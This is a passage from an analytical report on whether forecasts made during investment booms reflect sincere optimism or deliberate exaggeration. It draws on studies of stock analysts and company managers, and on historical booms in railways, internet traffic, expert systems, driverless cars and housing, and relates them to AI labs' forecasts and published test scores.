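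In an invented example, a regulated electricity company and a young software company each go on to earn $1.00 a share. When sentiment is low, analysts forecast $1.02 for the electricity company and $1.10 for the software company. When sentiment is high, they forecast $1.03 and $1.25. The error rises by 1 cent for the electricity company and 15 cents for the software company, and the 14-cent difference is the extra effect of sentiment on the company that is hard to value. Taking the difference removes anything that raises every error equally, such as a recession that nobody foresaw.

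Baker and Wurgler had found that sentiment predicts which shares will later do badly. When Hribar and McInnis added analysts' errors to a regression of returns on sentiment, sentiment lost a sizable fraction of its power to explain returns. High sentiment thus seems to inflate prices partly because people expect too much profit, and not only because they are more willing to gamble.

They also concluded that the bias was unlikely to be strategic, because their tests did not support the idea that analysts had exaggerated on purpose to drive up the market. In Snee's account, Hribar thinks that analysts with little information about a company unconsciously assume it will do as well as they expect the market to do. "Analysts rarely say they don't know," he said. Forecasts for the same companies became gloomier when sentiment fell, which supports his view, since an analyst who wanted to push up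 prices would have no reason to become more pessimistic. But an analyst who wanted to please clients might have one, because clients in a bad mood may prefer a report that agrees with them. The evidence against analysts trying to raise prices is therefore stronger than the evidence against them trying to please clients.

In Flyvbjerg and colleagues' account of forecasting errors, quick feedback corrects honest mistakes and leaves mainly deception. Analysts get feedback as soon as a company reports its earnings, yet their errors persisted for 23 years. If their bias is sincere, that persistence is hard to reconcile with the account.

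The sample is also effectively smaller than 646,000 observations, because sentiment has only one value a month. That gives 281 readings, which come from a handful of booms and slumps. One of the booms ended in the dot-com crash, which hurt young technology companies far more than electricity companies. If analysts in 1999 had judged the evidence sensibly and then been unlucky, their errors would still have been large, concentrated in companies that were hard to value, and made when sentiment was high. Taking the difference between the two kinds of company wouldn't remove the effect of a shock that hit one much harder than the other.

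Moods unrelated to the economy provide a cleaner test. Hsu (2016), in *Mood and Analyst Optimism and Accuracy*, found that analysts' forecasts were more optimistic and less accurate near holidays, and more pessimistic after disasters that killed many people. Holidays don't cause technology crashes a year later, so the extra error is hard to attribute to bad luck. Forecasts became more accurate after the disasters, presumably because the pessimism offset some of the analysts' usual optimism. These moods pass quickly, though, so their effects don't establish how strongly a boom lasting several years would affect forecasts.

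Chen and Pei, in *Opposites Attract and Likes Repel*, studied the same question using Seeking Alpha, a website where investors post opinions of shares. An analyst's forecasts for one company shifted towards the site's sentiment about the other companies the analyst covered, and shifted further when information about that one company was ambiguous. This fits Hribar's idea that analysts fill gaps in what they know with a general impression.

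There is contrary evidence about which companies are most affected. Kaplanski and Levy (2017) found that sentiment affected forecasts for profitable companies more than forecasts for loss-making ones. Hribar and McInnis themselves found no significant difference between profitable and loss-making companies in how sentiment was related to returns. But losses may be a poor guide to how hard a company is to value, which depends on several traits. For example, analysts may know a great deal about a mature company that makes a loss in a bad year.

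Investors don't seem to correct fully for analysts' optimism. Grinblatt, Jostova and Philipov predicted the bias in analysts' estimates and found that this predicted bias helped to forecast shares' later returns, especially for companies that were hard to value. Their study covers 2,640 US companies from 1986 to 2016, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *How an Excess of Stock Analyst Optimism Lands on Companies Least Deserving*. If investors fully discounted analysts' optimism, as they do managers' exaggeration in Stein's model, the predicted bias could not have forecast returns. An AI lab's inflated forecast might therefore mislead professional investors as well as customers and officials.

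### Company managers

*Investor sentiment and management earnings forecast bias* (Hurwitz, 2018) found that managers' earnings forecasts became more optimistic as investor sentiment rose, even though managers know things about their own companies that analysts do not, such as this month's orders. The study used 6,555 forecasts of annual earnings per share that managers issued between 1998 and 2010, and measured sentiment with the Michigan survey. The relationship was stronger at companies whose earnings were more uncertain, as it was for analysts.

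Hurwitz suggests that when a rising market lifts their company's shares, managers mistakenly credit their own skill and grow more confident about next year. The same explanation would fit the founders of an AI lab whose valuation had doubled in a few months.

Hurwitz looked at periods of low investor sentiment to separate sincere bias from exaggeration. A manager who wants to support the share price should issue more hopeful forecasts in these periods, but managers' forecasts were more pessimistic than in normal times. She concludes that the bias is probably unintentional, since managers gain little from pushing a low share price lower. This is good evidence, but a manager may deliberately choose a low forecast because it is easy to beat, and a gloomy market makes it easier to justify.

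Carrier Management (2022) reported on a University of Iowa survey of 357 financial officers at listed companies, many of whom seriously overestimated their ability to issue accurate earnings guidance. They planned to keep issuing it because analysts and investors dislike surprises. The survey doesn't link this confidence to sentiment, but people who think their forecasts are accurate have little reason to ask whether a boom has influenced those forecasts.

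In *Investor Sentiment and Corporate Disclosure*, Bergman and Roychowdhury (2008) describe managers who seem much more calculating. They also used the Michigan survey, but they studied when managers issue long-range forecasts and how those forecasts change other people's expectations. Managers used forecasts to "walk up" estimates of their future earnings when sentiment was low, and issued fewer long-range forecasts when it was high. A manager who thinks the market expects too much can keep the share price up by leaving those expectations uncorrected, without saying anything false.

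Such silence matters because managers' forecasts can lower inflated share prices. Seybert and Yang (2012), in *The Party's Over*, found that optimistic earnings expectations are an important link between high sentiment and overvalued shares, and that guidance from managers helps correct the overvaluation.

The two studies of managers can both be right about periods of low sentiment, even though Hurwitz found managers too pessimistic and Bergman and Roychowdhury found them raising the market's expectations. Hurwitz compared forecasts with the earnings that followed, whereas Bergman and Roychowdhury looked at how managers moved existing estimates. If analysts expect $0.80 a share, a manager forecasts $0.90 and the company earns $1.00, the manager has raised expectations by 10 cents but was still 10 cents too pessimistic. She may have shared some of the market's pessimism and also wanted to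 correct the rest of it.

Bergman and Roychowdhury's result weakens Hurwitz's case for sincere bias during booms, but not during slumps. If managers who think the market is too hopeful stop issuing forecasts, the remaining forecasts will come from more hopeful managers, and average optimism will rise even though nobody has changed their mind. This selection effect can't explain the pessimism Hurwitz found when sentiment was low, because the managers with the strongest reason to issue forecasts at such times are those who think the market is too gloomy.

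An AI lab could likewise let a boom continue by no longer repeating a forecast it has stopped believing. A reader who checks only the claims that labs publish would miss this. But the leaders of AI labs have made very bold long-range forecasts during the present boom. The managers Bergman and Roychowdhury studied held back forecasts when their honest view would have disappointed the market. This suggests that a chief executive who keeps making forecasts either expects more than investors do or is exaggerating, and the frequency of the forecasts can't show which.

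### Conflicts of interest

Analysts have their own reasons to mislead, since their employers may earn commissions when clients trade, or fees when a company sells shares through the employer. *Do Sell-Side Analysts Say "Buy" While Whispering "Sell"?* (Hirshleifer, Shi and Wu, 2024) cites evidence that analysts often publish overly optimistic recommendations to generate trades from small investors, while giving useful information to a much smaller audience of fund managers.

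Malmendier and Shanthikumar, in *Do Security Analysts Speak in Two Tongues?* (2014), devised a way to tell such strategy from sincere optimism. Analysts usually publish both a recommendation to buy, hold or sell a company's shares and a forecast of its earnings. An analyst who sincerely overrates the company should be too favourable in both. A strategic analyst will recommend the shares but issue a less optimistic earnings forecast, which the company's managers welcome because they can beat it. The recommendation and the forecast also reach different readers. Malmendier and Shanthikumar had earlier found that small investors tended to take recommendations literally, while large investors discounted them.

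Malmendier and Shanthikumar found that analysts often distorted their recommendations strategically, and did so more when they had stronger incentives to mislead. In a famous example, analysts at the broker Merrill Lynch disparaged shares in internal emails while recommending them to the public. The finding doesn't contradict Hribar and McInnis, who studied earnings forecasts rather than recommendations. The same analyst may be influenced by the market's mood when estimating profits and by the bank's fees when recommending a share.

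However, earnings forecasts may not be independent of recommendations. Research described in a Brigham Young University press release found that analysts bend their forecasts towards their own recommendations. Steve Glover, one of the researchers, thinks that most analysts don't do this on purpose. If he is right, an analyst who first recommends a share for strategic reasons may come to believe the recommendation. A test that compares the analyst's forecasts with their recommendations would then classify the optimism as sincere, even though it began strategically.

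The same comparison could work for AI labs, which also address several audiences. If a lab promises customers a breakthrough within a year but signs contracts that make sense only if the breakthrough takes five years, it is more likely that the lab is deliberately overstating its progress to customers. One mismatch would be weak evidence, because a contract can be cautious for other reasons, such as a lender's terms.

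Companies about to sell shares have the most obvious motive to exaggerate. Lang and Lundholm (2000), in *Voluntary Disclosure and Equity Offerings*, studied listed companies preparing to issue more shares. Beginning six months before the sale, these companies published far more information, especially the kinds they had the most discretion over. The increase remained after Lang and Lundholm allowed for the companies' current and future earnings, so good results don't fully explain it. It tended to be largest where existing shareholders were also selling, as Stein's model would predict.

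Publishing more before a share sale could simply help buyers, so Lang and Lundholm compared companies that had suddenly begun to publish more with companies that had published steadily. Share prices rose before the sale in both groups. When the companies announced that they would issue shares, prices fell only slightly at the steady publishers but much further at those that had increased their publicity. Investors seem to have marked those shares down because they concluded that some of the publicity was hype.

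The companies did not make more statements about the future before selling shares. The "gun-jumping" rules in US securities law discourage such statements by limiting what a company may publish before an offering. *Voluntary Disclosure and Information Asymmetry*, a later study, describes the rules as deliberately vague about when the quiet period begins, which makes it easier for the regulator to pursue suspected offenders. Regulators relaxed some of the limits in 2005, so companies today may behave differently from those that Lang and Lundholm observed. But their result suggests that companies can still increase other kinds of publicity when the law limits forecasts.

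A lab preparing to go public might therefore talk less about what AI will do in 2030 and publish more test scores, demonstrations and customer stories. OpenAI has been in roughly that position since it filed its draft prospectus in June 2026. To detect hype, a researcher would have to compare OpenAI's publications with those of a lab that had released as many models but wasn't preparing to sell shares, because labs also publish more when they have more models to release.

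### From earnings to capabilities

AI labs have most of the traits that make a company's earnings hard to forecast. They are young and grow extremely fast, and some have attracted investors while losing money. But they are also large, which may offer some protection against the effects of high investor sentiment. *Determinants of the relationship between investor sentiment and analysts’ private information production* shows that analysts gather less information of their own when sentiment is high, though the decline is smaller where institutions own more of a company's shares and where more investors bet against them. Very large listed companies attract both kinds of investor. OpenAI is still private, so sceptics can't bet against its shares directly.

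The studies are most relevant to labs' forecasts. Hribar and McInnis found the bias in forecasts of long-term growth as well as next year's earnings, and mood could influence a five-year forecast of AI progress at least as much. Lab executives are more like the managers Hurwitz studied than like analysts, because they too have private information. Neither study has much bearing on published test scores, which record what a model has already done. The nearest equivalent in a company's accounts is its reported earnings, which managers can inflate but don't have to predict.

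Earnings also depend on customers and competitors. Analysts may misjudge those during a boom, and a lab's engineers need not share that mistake.

There is even less evidence about judgements of danger. Baker and Wurgler's definition of sentiment includes unjustified beliefs about risk, but they mean the risk that an investor loses money. A shareholder may be right that a dangerous model is a safe investment if other people would bear most of the harm.

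Applying the same method to labs would raise the same problem as in the dot-com years, which is that one period cannot prove whether booms improve or ruin judgement. After 1999 the surprises were bad, so optimists proved wrong. By contrast, AI models improved quickly in 2025 and 2026 while investors were enthusiastic, so a study of those years alone might find that the most excited forecasters made the smallest errors.

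Hsu's use of holidays suggests a way round this problem. Researchers could look for changes in funding that have nothing to do with AI, such as an unexpected rise in interest rates. A lab could still have a good reason to make more cautious forecasts after such a rise, because it would expect to have less money for chips. Judgements of a model the lab has already trained would make a better test, because higher interest rates cannot change what that model can do. If the same staff lowered their rating of the model after the rise, without new test results, the change in funding would be the most likely reason.

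## Earlier technology booms: forecasts, outcomes and private records

AI labs forecast what a new technology will do, unlike stock-market analysts, who forecast the profits of existing companies. Promoters in earlier technology booms also made forecasts about new technologies, often while raising money, and historians can now compare some of those forecasts with the results. Private emails and personal financial records from two more recent booms, in internet shares and in housing, help to establish whether the optimists believed what they said.

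### British railways in the 1840s

In 1847 British investors spent about £44 million building railways, close to the national government's whole budget of about £50 million. Nearly all of the money came from private individuals, including Charles Darwin, John Stuart Mill and the Brontë sisters. To get the permission they needed from Parliament to force landowners to sell, promoters had to present estimates of a line's cost and revenue. Parliament approved 91 miles of railway in 1843, 2,700 in 1845 and 4,538 in 1846. *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets* (Odlyzko, 2010) compares the promoters' estimates with what the railways later earned.

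Specialists called traffic takers made the revenue estimates. They posted observers beside the roads for two weeks, day and night, to count stagecoaches. They typically assumed ten passengers for a four-horse coach and eight for a two-horse one, then doubled the total because they expected a railway to attract new travellers. Each passenger would pay two old pence a mile (a pound was 240 old pence). They assumed that goods traffic would not grow.

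This crude method worked well in a smaller railway boom in the 1830s. The table adds up figures that the historian M. C. Reed collected for six lines.

| | Estimate, 1836 | Result, 1843 | Result as share of estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Construction cost | £5.69 million | £11.60 million | 204% |
| Yearly revenue | £1.05 million | £0.84 million | 80% |
| Yearly running costs | £0.46 million | £0.32 million | 70% |
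| Yearly profit | £0.59 million | £0.52 million | 89% |
| Profit as a percentage of cost | 10.3% | 4.5% | |

The lines cost twice as much as planned, so they earned less than half the promised return. But revenue was only a fifth below forecast, and Odlyzko reckons that growth had brought it within 5 or 10% by 1845. The traffic takers were partly lucky, because their mistakes offset one another. In early 1843, the Edinburgh and Glasgow Railway carried 50% more passengers than forecast, but their journeys were 20% shorter and they paid 35% less per mile.

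Railway managers preferred to talk about passenger numbers rather than revenue. The claim that "traffic has exceeded the most sanguine expectations" became common, and even critics of the boom believed it. Passenger numbers had exceeded expectations but revenue had not, and "traffic" could mean either. The directors of the Birmingham and Gloucester Railway made the claim when part of their line opened, but in 1843 the full line earned 60% of its forecast revenue. Investors concluded from such reports that a traffic taker's estimate was a safe minimum.

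Railway revenue forecasts in the 1840s were too high. For the lines that Parliament approved in 1845, traffic takers forecast yearly revenue of 11.4% of the construction cost. By the end of 1850, companies had opened about 4,000 miles of the lines approved from 1844 to 1846. At that rate and the official cost of roughly £20,000 a mile, those lines should have earned £9.1 million a year (4,000 × £20,000 × 0.114). Odlyzko's most generous estimate of their actual revenue is £6 million a year, 34% less. He thinks the shortfall would probably have exceeded 50% if companies had built the other 4,000 miles that Parliament had approved.

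The main reason was probably that rival lines had counted the same travellers. Each line's forecast could be sensible on its own even though the forecasts together were impossible. The boom made an honest forecasting method less accurate because more investment produced more rival lines. Projects also got worse as the boom went on. At the York and North Midland Railway, where the Brontës had put most of their money, a shareholders' committee calculated that lines approved before 1845 returned 7.65%, those approved in 1845 returned 4.15%, and those approved in 1846 returned 0.07%.

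Investors could have used public figures and simple arithmetic to notice the problem. The government taxed stagecoaches by capacity, and a well-known reference book used the tax records to estimate that people had travelled 358 million miles by coach in 1834. The method that had worked in the 1830s was to double that kind of figure and charge two pence a mile, which gives 1,433 million pence, or about £6 million a year. Goods brought in 56% as much as passengers in 1845, which adds about £3 million, for a total of about £9 million for the whole country. The traffic takers' separate forecasts added up to at least £24 million. Investors hoped for a 10% return on the £200 million to £400 million that they thought the country would spend on railways. If running costs took a third of revenue, that return required revenue of £30 million to £60 million a year.

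Odlyzko's calculation was far from perfect, because it did not allow for the continued growth in travel. The railways earned £14.4 million in 1851 from a much smaller network than it assumes. An investor who made the calculation in 1845 would have learned that something was wrong with the forecasts, but not how much the railways would earn. Hardly anybody made it. *The Times* and *The Economist* warned loudly against the boom, but they mostly argued that the country couldn't afford to build so fast, and seldom asked whether enough people would buy tickets.

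The railway boom seems to have combined deliberate overstatement with sincere overoptimism. Odlyzko calls the cost estimates a "pious fraud" because engineers left out expenses that well-informed insiders knew were unavoidable, but he thinks most people believed the revenue forecasts. Candour could also lower a company's share price. In August 1846 George Carr Glyn, chairman of the London and North-Western Railway, told shareholders that he personally doubted whether the company could keep up its dividend. Some left at once to sell, and the shares fell from about 235 to 223 within two days.

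In *Cross-Section of a 'Bubble'*, Campbell (2010) disputes that investors were irrational. He compared the share prices of established railways with those of 20 large companies in other industries, mainly banks, insurers, canals and docks, in each of the 417 weeks from 1843 to 1850. After he adjusted for risk, dividends and their later growth, railway shares were not significantly more expensive than the others in any week. Buyers in 1845 were right that dividends would rise. The average dividend at established railways rose from 4.3% of the shares' face value in early 1843 to 7.2% in July 1847, then fell to 2.9% by the end of 1850.

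Campbell's result assumes that investors knew future dividends. When he allowed only for current dividends and risk, railway shares were significantly more expensive for between 31 and 110 weeks, depending on the method. He also studied only railways that were already running in 1843, because he needed companies that could pay dividends. The worst forecasts were for lines promoters proposed later, so his study is stronger evidence about share prices than about the forecasts.

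### Internet traffic in the late 1990s

During the dot-com boom, executives of the telecommunications company WorldCom and its network subsidiary UUNet told audiences that internet traffic was doubling about every 100 days. Many people made similar claims. Odlyzko's *Internet traffic growth* quotes *Business Week*, which wrote in October 2000 that traffic was doubling every three months, and Reed Hundt, a former head of the US communications regulator, who said it was doubling every 90 days. Odlyzko complained that nobody produced hard data to support these claims.

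A year has 365 / 100 = 3.65 periods of 100 days, so traffic that doubles in each of them grows by a factor of

2^3.65 ≈ 12.5

in a year. Traffic that doubles once a year grows by a factor of 2. The gap widens quickly because the growth compounds:

| After | Doubling every 100 days | Doubling every year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 12.5 times | 2 times |
| 3 years | about 2,000 times | 8 times |
| 5 years | about 312,000 times | 32 times |

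The true figure was available during the boom. *The size and growth rate of the Internet* (Coffman and Odlyzko, 1998) estimated that traffic on the public internet was growing by about 100% a year, or one doubling. Coffman and Odlyzko worked at the research laboratories of AT&T, a telephone company with some reason to play down a newer rival, but they published their estimates for others to check. They also expected data traffic in the United States to overtake telephone calls around 2002. If that took four more doublings, it would take four years at their estimated rate but only 400 days at the rate WorldCom claimed, so anyone who believed WorldCom should have expected data to overtake calls by the end of 1999. Odlyzko's *Internet growth* repeated the estimate while WorldCom's claim was still spreading, and noted that even 100% a year was unprecedented.

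Telecommunications companies meanwhile built for the faster rate, or something closer to it. Coffman and Odlyzko write in *Growth of the Internet* that rapid growth, and the belief that it was even faster, led to a surge of investment in networks. The crash came in 2000, when investors realised that the capacity in place and under construction greatly exceeded demand. In his work on railways, Odlyzko puts the cost of the new long-distance fibre networks in the United States at around $100 billion. Coffman and Odlyzko thought that demand might catch up within a few years if traffic kept doubling every year. At that rate, a network with eight times the capacity it needs fills up in three years, but many companies with debts to pay couldn't wait that long.

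The people who started the claim may not have been lying. In 2010 Odlyzko asked about its history in *off-topic*, a thread on a mailing list for network operators. One participant who had worked in the industry in 2000 replied that traffic at the time was growing by far less than 12.55 times a year. But Yu (2010) recalled in the same thread that the original statement described UUNet's own traffic and was based on statistics the company had collected over some period. She thought it unfair to assume that anyone had deliberately misled the public.

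Her account is plausible, since internet traffic did grow roughly tenfold a year for a time in 1995 and 1996, when the web was new. As people repeated a correct measurement of one network in that exceptional period, it could have become a false claim about the whole internet. This defence is weaker for WorldCom's executives, because the company ran one of the largest networks and could have checked its recent growth. Yet around 2000 WorldCom's Mike O'Dell was still predicting that traffic would grow at least a millionfold in five years.

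### Expert systems in the 1980s

An expert system is a program that uses rules collected from human specialists to do tasks such as diagnosing a fault or working out which parts a computer order needs. In the early 1980s, these programs set off a commercial boom in AI. Large companies such as Texas Instruments and the oil-services firm Schlumberger set up AI groups, Japan's government financed a "fifth generation" of computers, and DARPA, the US military's research agency, began a programme meant to produce self-driving vehicles.

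Some of the field's leading researchers were worried. *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985) is the transcript of a 1984 conference discussion of the boom between five of them and a science journalist. Drew McDermott of Yale opened by describing a worst case in which, within five years, the military programme collapsed, Japan gave up, every start-up failed and nobody could get funding for anything connected with AI. He said some people called this the "AI Winter".

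Roger Schank, also of Yale, explained how it might come about. A DARPA official had told him that the agency had more money for research than researchers to spend it on. Large companies were staffing their AI groups with people who had barely worked in the field, many of whom had just read a book about it. These groups would produce less than their managers expected, the companies' presidents would complain to senior officials at the defence department, and the research money would disappear. If Schank was right, a boom can make assessments worse even if it makes no one more optimistic, because it puts less experienced people in charge of them.

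As an example of people overestimating AI, Schank described a property developer who wanted to build a business park for expert-system companies. The developer thought that an expert system held everything its human expert knew. When Schank told him that nobody knew how to do that yet, the developer replied that this was what expert systems were. Schank also admitted that he had fallen short of his own promises. Ten years earlier, when a colleague warned him that he was promising too much, he had answered that he could do it all in ten years.

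Others on the panel were more optimistic. Ron Ohlander of DARPA expected many failures but enough successes to keep money coming in, and thought government funding was likely to rise. John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University had worked on R1, an expert system used by the computer maker Digital Equipment. He doubted that disappointed customers would turn against AI, because they would still have got something useful.

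Then a member of the audience asked for examples of other expert systems that had succeeded in the previous five years. John McDermott listed several, but said that he wasn't directly involved with most of them and didn't know how their owners used them. He could say more about Digital's own systems, and he expected the list of successes to be much longer in a few years.

The pessimists were closer to the truth. Sales of specialised AI computers collapsed in 1987, DARPA cut its spending on AI soon afterwards, and Japan ended its project in 1992 without reaching the main goals. B. Chandrasekaran of Ohio State University, who had forecast an "AI dusk" in which the bubble shrank without bursting, was also partly right, because some expert systems remained worth using.

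The warnings are easy to overstate. Drew McDermott said that he didn't think the worst case very likely, "nor even a milder version of it". The panel was held to discuss whether expectations were too high, so we can't tell from it how many researchers thought they were. It is good evidence only that insiders could see the danger and argue about it in public while money was plentiful. Opinions also didn't always match financial interests, since Schank gave the strongest warning although he had founded an AI company himself.

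### Driverless cars

Companies developing driverless cars often announced when people would be able to use them. In 2012 Sergey Brin, a founder of Google, said that ordinary people would have access to the technology within five years. Ford promised in 2016 to have cars without steering wheels carrying paying passengers by 2021. General Motors planned to start a driverless taxi service in 2019. In April 2019 Elon Musk said that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the next year, and in May the company raised about $2.7 billion from investors.

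All of these dates passed. General Motors postponed its launch and stopped funding robotaxis in 2024. Ford closed its driverless-car venture in 2022, and Tesla began a small service in 2025. Google's project, now a separate company called Waymo, opened a driverless service to the public in part of the Phoenix area in October 2020. By November 2026 it was giving more than half a million rides a week, as *Fortune* reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*. That month California also barred Waymo's cars from freeways after several drove into a construction closure.

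Brin was three years late or nearly a decade late, depending on what counts as access for ordinary people. Residents of one suburb could take a ride in 2020, but most Americans still couldn't in 2026. A forecast with such a vague milestone is hard to score, and its author can always choose the most favorable reading. Brin was right about the direction, though, and anyone who decided in 2020 that the technology would never work made a worse mistake.

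Outsiders could have checked one part of the promises, which was how soon a company could demonstrate that its cars were safe. In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, worked out how far driverless cars would have to travel without killing anyone to show that they were at least as safe as human drivers. Americans suffered about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. If driverless cars had the same death rate *r*, the chance of no deaths in *n* miles would be about *e*^(−*rn*). For that chance to fall to 5%, *rn* must be about 3, so

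*n* ≈ 3 / (1.09 / 100,000,000) ≈ 275 million miles

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about twelve and a half years to cover the roughly 275 million miles needed for good evidence about deaths. Waymo reached that scale only in 2026. Its analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles up to June of that year, which *Fortune* also reported, found 82% fewer crashes with injuries than comparable human drivers have. Injuries are much more common than deaths, so a company could show progress on them with far less driving. The small test fleets that existed before 2020 therefore couldn't have provided good evidence about deaths by that year, though a company could still have launched a service without it.

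Engineers' underestimates of the number of rare situations on the road could explain these missed dates, but so could executives' desire to raise money. Only a record of what they thought in private could distinguish between these explanations.

### Merrill Lynch's emails

Such a record came to light after the dot-com crash. The investment bank Merrill Lynch, where Henry Blodget had been the senior internet analyst, recommended shares to the public while seeking fees from the companies that issued them. In April 2002 Eliot Spitzer, the attorney general of New York, published emails in which the bank's analysts disparaged shares they were recommending. The analysts called some of the shares "crap", according to Out-Law's *Merrill Lynch agrees to e-mail monitoring and pays $100 million*.

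The investigators compared each analyst's published opinion of a company with what the same analyst wrote to colleagues about it. This tests for deliberate overstatement regardless of how the shares later performed. An analyst can be sincerely wrong about a company that fails, but she misleads her readers if she recommends one she privately thinks is worthless, even if it then does well.

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) settled charges against Merrill Lynch and Henry Blodget in 2003 (*Merrill Lynch, Pierce, Fenner & Smith Incorporated; Henry M. Blodget*, 2003). It alleged that Blodget had issued misleading reports on GoTo.com that contradicted negative opinions he or his colleagues had expressed privately. The SEC also cited his reports on six other internet companies, all from 1999 to 2001.

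Merrill Lynch at first rejected Spitzer's conclusions as "just plain wrong". In a statement quoted by Out-Law, the bank said he had taken a limited number of emails out of context, and that an email is one piece of a continuing conversation, not its conclusion. Later that month Merrill's chief executive, David Komansky, apologised for the emails (CNN/Money, 2002), and the bank then paid $100 million to settle the case.

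The bank's objection still has some force as a point about evidence. People exaggerate in emails, and an analyst may doubt a company but change her mind within days. An analyst who called a company "crap" might have meant that the business was bad but still expected its shares to rise. More importantly, Spitzer's office was building a legal case, so it looked for the most damaging messages. These show that some analysts privately contradicted their published ratings, but not how often. To estimate that, a researcher would have to take a random sample of the bank's ratings and read every email about each company, including those consistent with the ratings.

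The emails are more useful as evidence of motive. CNN/Money reported that some of them suggested analysts were uncomfortable with pressure from investment-banking clients, who might react badly to negative comments. This pressure linked funding directly to assessment and did not depend on general optimism.

### Home purchases before the housing crash

House prices across 20 large American cities doubled between 2000 and 2006, then fell by more than 30%. Banks helped drive the boom through securitisation, which meant bundling mortgages into securities for investors. After the crash, many people assumed that the bankers had seen it coming and kept selling the securities anyway. Cheng, Raina and Xiong (2014), in *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble*, tested this by examining what securitisation managers did with their own homes. Bénabou cites this kind of evidence for sincere belief.

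The researchers took names from the registration list for the industry's largest conference, held in early 2006, and searched public property records until they had 400 mid-level managers. They also built two comparison groups of 400 people each. The first was analysts who covered large companies other than housebuilders. These analysts worked for similar firms and also earned more during the boom, but had no special knowledge of mortgages. The second was lawyers who didn't specialise in property, matched to the managers by age and place of work.

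A manager who foresaw the crash might have sold a home before it came. Timing a sale is difficult and moving is costly, so Cheng and colleagues also looked at whether managers were cautious about buying, a weaker sign of awareness. They counted how often people who already owned a home bought another or moved to a more expensive one. They left out first homes, since people often buy those when they marry or have children, whatever they think of prices. For each year they divided the number of transactions by the number of people who could have made one. The table gives the results per 100 homeowners.

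| | Securitisation managers | Analysts | Lawyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bought another home or a dearer one, 2004 | 9.7 | 8.1 | 5.4 |
| 2005 | 12.1 | 7.0 | 8.2 |
| 2006 | 7.3 | 6.5 | 6.2 |
| Sold a home without replacing it, 2004 | 4.0 | 5.0 | 3.4 |
| 2005 | 2.4 | 4.4 | 6.0 |
| 2006 | 3.0 | 4.0 | 1.9 |

The managers bought more than the analysts or the lawyers in all three years, and they sold less than the analysts. Adjusted for age and for owning several homes, their buying rate in 2005 was 6.8 per 100 higher than the analysts', a difference very unlikely to be chance. It was 3.7 per 100 higher than the lawyers', which could have been chance.

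Cheng and colleagues also compared the results of each person's home purchases and sales from 2000 to 2010 with the results of keeping the homes they owned at the start. By this measure, managers did 2.7 percentage points worse than analysts. The differences among managers are even harder to reconcile with foresight. Managers who sold mortgage securities did 6 points worse than those who bought them, although the sellers should have known most about the quality of the loans. Managers at the firms that fared worst in the crisis did 6.7 points worse than those at the firms that fared best.

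The managers may have bought homes during the boom because they had more money, but their purchases do not suggest that they expected a crash. Their average income at the time of purchase rose from $246,000 before the boom to $339,000 during it, a larger increase than the analysts had. Someone who expected a crash would also have expected those bonuses to end, and so would have bought a cheaper home relative to income. On average, the managers paid 3.4 times their income during the boom, up from 3.2 times before it. They also did not borrow unusually large shares of the price, as people might if they planned to leave their lender with the loss. They sold somewhat more than the other groups in 2007 and 2008, but the extra sales came mainly from people who had lost their jobs.

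The study has limits, most of which Cheng and colleagues point out. They couldn't see whether managers had protected themselves in other ways, such as betting against housebuilders' shares. Failing to foresee the crash also doesn't necessarily mean the managers were biased, since a sensible person with all the available information might have missed it too. Only the managers' extra buying suggests that they were more optimistic than others, and that result is firm when they are compared with the analysts but not with the lawyers.

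The managers' homes are weak evidence of what they thought of subprime mortgages, which lenders gave to people with poor credit, because the managers didn't have such loans themselves. Lawsuits after the crash uncovered emails in which people who issued mortgage securities called them garbage. But a manager could have known that a particular security was bad and still believed that house prices would keep rising. Similarly, an AI researcher could privately dismiss one of her lab's test scores and still believe the lab's forecast for the next five years, so evidence that someone deliberately overstated one claim doesn't establish what they believe about others.

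### Hindsight and forecasts that were too low

These episodes are famous because they ended badly, or at least late, so we can't use them to estimate how often booms produce bad forecasts. A list of famous successes, which could include the railway boom of the 1830s, would give the opposite impression. *This time is different* (Odlyzko, 2010) describes that boom as wildly speculative but profitable for investors, with spending comparable, as a share of the economy, to about $2 trillion in the United States today. Its first phase ended in a crash, but within a few years the new lines were doing well and people thought that investors had given up too soon. Investors in the 1840s knew this history, and could answer sceptics who called railways overpriced by pointing out that sceptics had said the same in the 1830s.

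Some well-known forecasts were far too low. In the early 1980s the consultancy McKinsey predicted for AT&T that the United States would have 800,000 mobile phone subscribers by 2000, but the actual number was more than 100 million. McKinsey made that forecast before the mobile phone boom, but the economist Paul Krugman made a low forecast during the dot-com boom. He wrote in 1998 that by about 2005 it would be clear that the internet had affected the economy no more than the fax machine. Odlyzko, who collects such examples, thinks promoters tend to be too optimistic but are too cautious in a significant fraction of cases.

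Whether a forecast looks right can also depend on when it is judged. Railway enthusiasts in 1845 imagined a British network of 20,000 to 30,000 miles within about six years. The country had under 7,000 miles in 1851, but about 24,000 in the early 1920s. At the height of the boom, William Aytoun published a satire about a railway through a Scottish valley too empty to need one. By 1894, the valley that readers took to be his model had two railways. An investor who needed a return within ten years was right to call the enthusiasts wrong, but a historian of transport might say they had misjudged the timing.

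People often defend booms by pointing to what they leave behind. The usual example is that investors lost money but Britain got its railways. Harford (2025), in *Are bubbles good, actually?*, put this argument to three historians of bubbles, including Odlyzko, who were less optimistic. Britain could have gained from the railways even if their promoters misled shareholders, so the railways' usefulness does not justify the forecasts.

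Hindsight also makes the doubters look more accurate than they were, because historians know which warnings came true and so which ones to look for. In 1845 an investor would have heard dozens of objections to railways. One was that they would make horses scarce, but railways increased the demand for horses, which had to carry people and goods to the stations. Supporters had been just as wrong about this. A fairer test would start from a list of forecasts compiled before the outcomes were known, and would count the sceptics' mistakes as well as the promoters'.

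This problem affects comparisons within a boom less. Cheng and colleagues chose a famous crash to study, but the managers, analysts and lawyers they compared all lived through it, so the choice of episode can't explain why the managers bought more houses than the analysts.

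## Audits of the test results that labs publish

It took years to find out that railway promoters' forecasts were wrong, but outsiders can check an AI lab's test scores within days of a launch. A published score may mislead because it is wrong or because the lab chose it over less flattering ones. Even a correct and fairly chosen score may poorly predict how well the model does real work. Audits have put the most effort into finding wrong scores, and they have found few.

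### How a lab produces a score

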